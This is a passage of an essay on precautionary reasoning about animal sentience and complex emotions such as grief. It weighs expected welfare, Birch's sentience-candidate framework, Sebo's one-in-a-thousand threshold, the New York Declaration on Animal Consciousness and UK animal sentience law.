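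Guilt in dogs is a similar case. An owner who mistakes her dog's fear for guilt may go on scolding it, which makes its life worse. It is therefore safer for the dog if she doubts the more complex emotion, guilt. By contrast, an owner who wrongly thinks her dog is jealous will probably pay it more attention.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Generalizing from these cases, Birch thinks advisers should affirm that an animal has a mental state when doing so maximizes expected welfare, which is the average welfare of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

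Suppose a zoo elephant's companion has died, and the probability that she will grieve is 0.2. If she grieves and the keepers do nothing, she loses 100 units of welfare. They could prevent that loss by letting her stay with the body for a day, but this would disrupt her feeding and reduce her welfare by 10 units whether or not she grieves. The expected loss from doing nothing is 20 units (0.2 × 100), which is more than 10, so the keepers should let her stay, even though she probably won't grieve.

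Now suppose the keepers can help her only by bringing in a new companion. If she is grieving, this works just as well, and her loss is the same 10 units. If she isn't, the stranger only causes her stress, and her loss is 40. The expected loss is then 34 units (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 40), so the keepers should leave her alone.

| What the keepers do | Loss if she grieves | Loss if she doesn't | Expected loss |
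|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Let her stay with the body | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Bring in a new companion | 10 | 40 | 34 |

The same reasoning gives the probability of grief at which the keepers should change their minds. The odds that she is grieving have to exceed the harm of acting when she isn't, divided by the harm of failing to act when she is. For letting her stay with the body, those odds are 10 to 90, a probability of 10%. For the new companion they are 40 to 90, or about 31%. So the same evidence can justify letting her stay with the body without justifying a new companion, and a keeper who asks whether there is "enough evidence of grief" needs to say which action it would support.

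These numbers are invented, and Birch admits that the real ones are often missing in practice. Scientists don't agree on how to measure welfare or compare it between species. He adds that the effects on welfare are harder to work out for more complex mental capacities. We have a rough idea of the harm done by leaving pain untreated but not of the harm done by ignoring a rat's regret.

The rule also has a strange consequence. Because advisers count only the welfare of animals, any probability above zero, however small, would be enough to justify a protection that does the animals no harm. Birch's own rule for pain is stricter because it requires credible evidence. This requirement seems wise, but it needs a justification beyond expected welfare, such as the advisers' duty not to tell a government more than they know.

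### Precautionary principles

A precautionary principle allows people to guard against a serious harm before they are certain it will happen. Birch's *Animal Sentience and the Precautionary Principle* (2017) has separate rules for evidence and for action. Under the rule for evidence, lawmakers should treat a whole order of animals as sentient if sound experiments have found at least one credible sign of sentience in at least one of its species. Asking for separate evidence about each species would be hopeless for an order like the decapod crustaceans, which includes crabs and lobsters and has roughly 15,000 species. Under the rule for action, animal protection law should cover every order that meets this standard of evidence.

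Some commentators thought the standard of evidence was too strict. Heather Browning replied that anecdotes can be evidence too, and Rachael Brown that a result can be scientific without being statistically significant. For complex emotions, however, the standard would be far too lenient. Prairie voles console their mates, but the closely related meadow voles don't. Under a rule that generalized from one species to its whole order, we would attribute concern for companions to meadow voles, mice and squirrels, although the experiments found it only in prairie voles.

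Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, replaces the claim that an animal is sentient with the more modest claim that it is a "sentience candidate". An animal qualifies if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is detailed enough to help people design precautions. The evidence needn't show that sentience is likely. All adult vertebrates qualify, along with octopuses, crabs and adult insects. Spiders, snails and insect larvae are "investigation priorities", meaning the evidence falls short of this standard but researchers urgently need more.

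According to Birch, anyone who makes a decision that might cause a sentience candidate to suffer is reckless or negligent if they don't consider what precautions would be proportionate. A cook who boils crabs alive doesn't have to prove that they feel nothing, but he does have to find out why scientists think they might feel something, and consider stunning them first. People who want to ban the practice must give positive evidence that crabs may be sentient, since it isn't enough that nobody can rule it out, and must show that a ban would be proportionate. This division is fairer than making one side prove everything.

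Birch no longer thinks a calculation can settle which precautions are proportionate, because people disagree too deeply about how to weigh an animal's suffering against benefits such as medical knowledge. He would ask a panel of randomly chosen citizens to apply four tests. The precaution must be permissible in principle, reduce the risk enough, impose no greater burden than that requires, and be consistent with how society handles similar risks. Scientists would tell the panel how likely each outcome is, but the citizens would decide what level of risk is acceptable. A panel might sometimes decide to do nothing, for example if dust mites turned out to be sentience candidates, because there might be no reasonable way to help them.

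### Surgery on newborns

In 1985, surgeons spent hours repairing a heart defect in Jeffrey Lawson, a premature baby. They gave him a drug to stop him moving, but no anaesthetic or pain relief, and he died five weeks later. When his mother, Jill Lawson, asked why, the anaesthesiologist said that Jeffrey had been too sick to tolerate powerful anaesthetics, and that in any case nobody had shown her that premature babies feel pain. Birch, who recounts the case, says this way of operating on newborns was widespread at the time.

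While Lawson campaigned against the practice, K. J. S. Anand, a doctoral student at Oxford, led a trial that compared newborns' reactions to surgery under light and deep anaesthesia. Under light anaesthesia, the babies' stress response was three to five times greater than adults'. In 1987 the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American Society of Anesthesiology jointly recommended anaesthesia and pain relief for newborns.

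Doctors changed their practice without waiting for proof that newborns feel pain. Anand and Paul Hickey wrote that none of their data showed whether the babies experienced anything. But the babies' strong stress response was dangerous in itself, which was a good reason to prevent it even if they felt nothing. The same reasoning can help with complex emotions. If a bereaved baboon has raised stress hormones for weeks, a zoo has reason to reduce her stress whether or not she is grieving.

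The surgeons' default was wrong mainly because they acted on it. Anyone could reasonably have been unsure in 1985 what a premature baby feels, but that uncertainty didn't justify operating as if the baby felt nothing. Birch's most charitable explanation is that doctors worried more about the dangers of anaesthetics than about pain. Those dangers were real, and the doctors were right to consider them, but they should also have considered that operating on a baby under such stress might be more dangerous than the anaesthetic.

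The case is weaker support for precautions with animals, because newborns belong to a species whose adults can tell us that surgery hurts, so the probability that they feel pain was high from the start. It is also a case we remember because the denial was mistaken. Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, concludes that overconfidence about the absence of sentience has repeatedly led people to neglect serious risks. That seems true, but we can't get a fair count of the opposite mistake from history, because when someone takes a precaution for an animal that feels nothing, usually nobody finds out.

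### The character of the person deciding

Knutsson and Munthe (2017) argue in *A Virtue of Precaution Regarding the Moral Status of Animals with Uncertain Sentience* that a decent person at least recognizes that fish, crabs, snails and insects might matter morally, and is cautious about them. On this view, a cook who drops a crab into boiling water without a thought has a character flaw, even if crabs turn out to feel nothing.

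This approach has an advantage over calculation because a person can be attentive without knowing any probabilities. It also fits complex emotions well. A farmer who watches how a cow behaves after losing her calf, and would change his methods if he saw signs of lasting distress, is doing something right even if he can't say how likely grief is. Faunalytics' *The Precautionary Principle And Sentience*, a summary of the paper, quotes the paper's description of the argument as "focused on character rather than immediate action-guidance". The argument implies that the farmer should care whether the cow is grieving, but he still needs something like expected welfare or proportionality to decide whether to separate her from her calf.

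### Sebo and the one-in-a-thousand chance

In *The Moral Problem of Other Minds*, Sebo (2018) compares three ways of treating a being that may be sentient. An "incautionary" principle permits us to treat it as if it isn't. A precautionary principle requires us to treat it as if it is. An expected value principle requires us to multiply the probability that it is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were. He finds the precautionary and expected value principles more plausible than the incautionary one.

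The incautionary, precautionary and expected value principles can lead to different decisions. Suppose a crab has a 0.2 probability of being sentient, and boiling it would do 100 units of harm if it is. Under the incautionary principle, the cook may count no harm at all. Under the precautionary principle he must count 100 units, and under the expected value principle he must count 20. If stunning the crab would be a burden to him equivalent to 10 units of harm, he should do it under either of the last two principles. If the burden is 50 units, only the precautionary principle requires it. The expected value principle seems better here, because under the precautionary one, an animal that probably isn't sentient is treated the same as one that almost certainly is.

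Sebo (2024) argues in *The Edge of the Moral Circle* that a being deserves some moral consideration if there is at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that it matters. We already take such chances seriously in other settings. A driver who knew there was a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting a child at the next corner should slow down. The consideration owed to a being may be slight. Its possible interests should be one factor in the decision, but they need not prevail. Even so, Sebo (2022) argues in *Moral Circle Explosion* that we owe some consideration to quintillions of beings, including invertebrates and perhaps some AI systems, which Birch also thinks may qualify.

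Sebo describes his own position as more radical than Birch's. Birch sets no numerical threshold but seems to have a higher one in mind than Sebo does, and he requires evidence that can guide precautions. Sebo wants us to allow for uncertainty about ethics as well as about animals, since something other than sentience might give a being moral status. His reasoning could make complex emotions matter even to someone who thinks sentience is probably enough for moral status. If she gives a one-in-ten chance to Jaworska's view that the capacity to care brings full moral status, evidence that voles care about their mates should have some effect on how she thinks we should treat voles. Sebo notes that Birch has expressed doubt about arguments of this kind.

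### Could tiny probabilities swamp everything?

When the number of animals is large enough, even a small chance that they matter can outweigh nearly everything else. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) puts the number of insects at about 10<sup>19</sup>. If each insect had one millionth of a human's capacity for good and bad experiences, their combined capacity would equal that of ten trillion people, more than a thousand times the human population. At a 10% chance of this, their expected interests would still outweigh ours by more than a hundred to one, and even at a one-in-a-thousand chance, they would slightly outweigh ours.

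Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think that Sebo's principles bring him close to this conclusion, but that he then backs away from it. Sebo argues, for instance, that we often don't know how to help insects, that people have closer relationships with one another, and that humanity has to look after itself before it can look after others. They reply that these reasons are practical and may not last. If we learnt how to help insects, we would still have to take their numbers into account.

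The objection is serious, but in the case of insects the problem comes from adding up tiny interests across enormous numbers of animals, which Korsgaard and others reject for independent reasons. Certainty would not remove it. If we *knew* that insects had a millionth of our capacity for experience, the total would be larger still. Probability matters more for microbes, where a minute chance of sentience, multiplied by a vast population, could dominate every decision. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also discuss this problem, under the name "Pascal's bugging". A threshold would prevent it, but if chances below one in a thousand counted for nothing, a slight change in the evidence could take a being from mattering a little to not mattering at all. Birch's demand for positive evidence is less arbitrary, because it excludes microbes on the grounds that the case for their sentience is too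 speculative.

Complex emotions seldom raise this problem, since nobody has serious evidence of grief in microbes. The cases seriously in question are like the elephant's, in which the probability of such emotions is modest, the animals are few, and helping them would require little sacrifice.

### Costs to people and other animals

Faunalytics quotes the line "Precaution cuts both ways" from the paper on the virtue of precaution. If fish might feel pain, restricting fishing seems cautious. But a restriction would certainly harm people who live by fishing, so waiting for better evidence also seems cautious. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong use this example to argue that appealing to caution doesn't settle which harm to be cautious about. They add that liberty matters too. John Stuart Mill thought that society may restrict people only to prevent harm to others, and if speculative harms counted,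 people would lose many of their freedoms. This reasoning puts the burden of proof on those who want a restriction.

Birch answers that the two mistakes usually aren't equally bad. People tend to do terrible harm when they treat a sentient being as if it felt nothing, while the harm from protecting a being that feels nothing is often smaller and easier to control. This is plausible for stunning a crab, but not for a ban on experiments that might lead to a cure for a disease. Żuradzki (2026), in *The varieties of precaution*, asks for a justification that better accounts for the differences between such cases. *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* supports a threshold for action but proposes changes that would reduce false positives.

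The test of proportionality partly answers the worry about liberty, because people who want a restriction still have to argue that its benefits justify its drawbacks. But the result depends heavily on who applies the test. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong expect citizens' panels to favour established human interests, since every member is human. Sebo reports a related worry from the legal scholar John Adenitire, that people who prefer the status quo can in effect veto a reform if it has to be acceptable to every reasonable view. So Birch's procedure may in practice protect animals less than their defenders want, even though critics find his principle too strong.

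Mistaken precautions can also harm animals. Suppose a dairy farm can afford either to separate cows and calves more gradually, in case the cows grieve, or to treat lameness, which certainly hurts. If the farm chooses gradual separation and cows don't grieve, lame cows will have gone untreated because of the mistake. This doesn't mean the farm should ignore the chance of grief, but a campaigner who calls for a precaution should be ready to say why it is better than the other uses of the money.

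### Can precaution pass for evidence?

On April 19, 2024, a conference at New York University launched the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which Andrews, Birch and Sebo had drafted with 39 other scholars. The declaration says there is "strong scientific support" for conscious experience in other mammals and in birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects. It also says that when there is such a possibility, it is irresponsible to ignore it in decisions that affect the animal.

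A critic in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, called the declaration a "broad overstatement" that could hurt scientific research. One danger is that the public, or scientists themselves, will treat a reason for caution as a finding. The declaration makes this somewhat more likely because it combines two claims about the evidence with a moral claim, and a scientist who signs it lends the same authority to all three. Andrews says she and her colleagues chose a declaration over a review paper to show how broad the agreement is. But they invited people to sign if they agreed, so the nearly 600 signatures so far don't show what share of experts would refuse.

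"Realistic possibility" is also vague. UK civil servants often use a standard scale on which the phrase applies only to outcomes with a probability of at least 40%. Birch, who describes this scale, thinks that figure is too high. Sebo uses "realistic" and "non-negligible" together, and sets his own threshold at one in a thousand. So two people could sign the declaration while disagreeing widely about how likely a bee is to be conscious.

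The best remedy is to report the evidence and the decision separately. An adviser can tell a minister that an animal is probably not sentient but that the precaution is worth taking anyway, as the keepers could say about the elephant. This is a reason to prefer Birch's later framework to his earlier one. Under the earlier rule, advisers would have *affirmed* that an animal feels pain on evidence they knew to be inconclusive, which could easily mislead people who didn't know how little evidence the rule required. Calling an animal a sentience candidate avoids this problem.

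The declaration also does not support claims that animals have complex emotions, because it concerns only whether they have conscious experiences of any kind. Citing it as evidence that cows grieve is the mistake the critics fear.

### The law in the UK

The UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 began as a promise to replace an EU commitment that lapsed when the UK left. The first draft covered only vertebrates. After animal welfare organizations complained, the government asked a team led by Birch to review the evidence on sentience in octopuses, crabs and their relatives. The team examined more than 300 studies and recommended including both groups, which the government agreed to do. Birch emphasizes that the team never claimed to be certain.

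Legal recognition hasn't brought consistent protection. *Breaking News* (Veit, 2026) explains that the Animal Welfare Act 2006 still excludes octopuses, crabs and lobsters. The law on animal experiments covers octopuses but not crabs, although the rules on welfare at the time of killing apply to crabs. The government's own Animal Sentience Committee pointed out these inconsistencies in January 2026.

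On November 26, 2026, Veit and 125 other academics and professionals published an open letter to two ministers. They asked the government to bring the other laws into line with the 2022 Act and to set up a clear process for deciding when new evidence should lead to a formal review. Ministers can already add animals to the Act, but no standing process determines when they should consider doing so. The signatories think this matters most for insects, which companies now farm for food and animal feed.

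Their second request is sensible, because without a process the timing of a review depends on who happens to be campaigning. The letter covers only adding animals, but a good process would also consider removing them, since a precaution based on incomplete evidence should be open to revision either way. Birch's own framework calls for revisiting decisions whenever significant new evidence appears.

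A process of this kind would still do little for the farmer's cow, because the law already recognizes her as sentient. The uncertainty is about what she feels when her calf is gone. Willa Lane and Nicola Clayton argue in *Dimensional welfare beyond pain* (2026) that legal protections should cover more than pain and should reflect the different dimensions of each kind of animal's experience. For cows, that would mean reviewing the evidence on separation and grief as well as injury, and asking whether the chance of grief is high enough to justify each proposed change to dairy farming.
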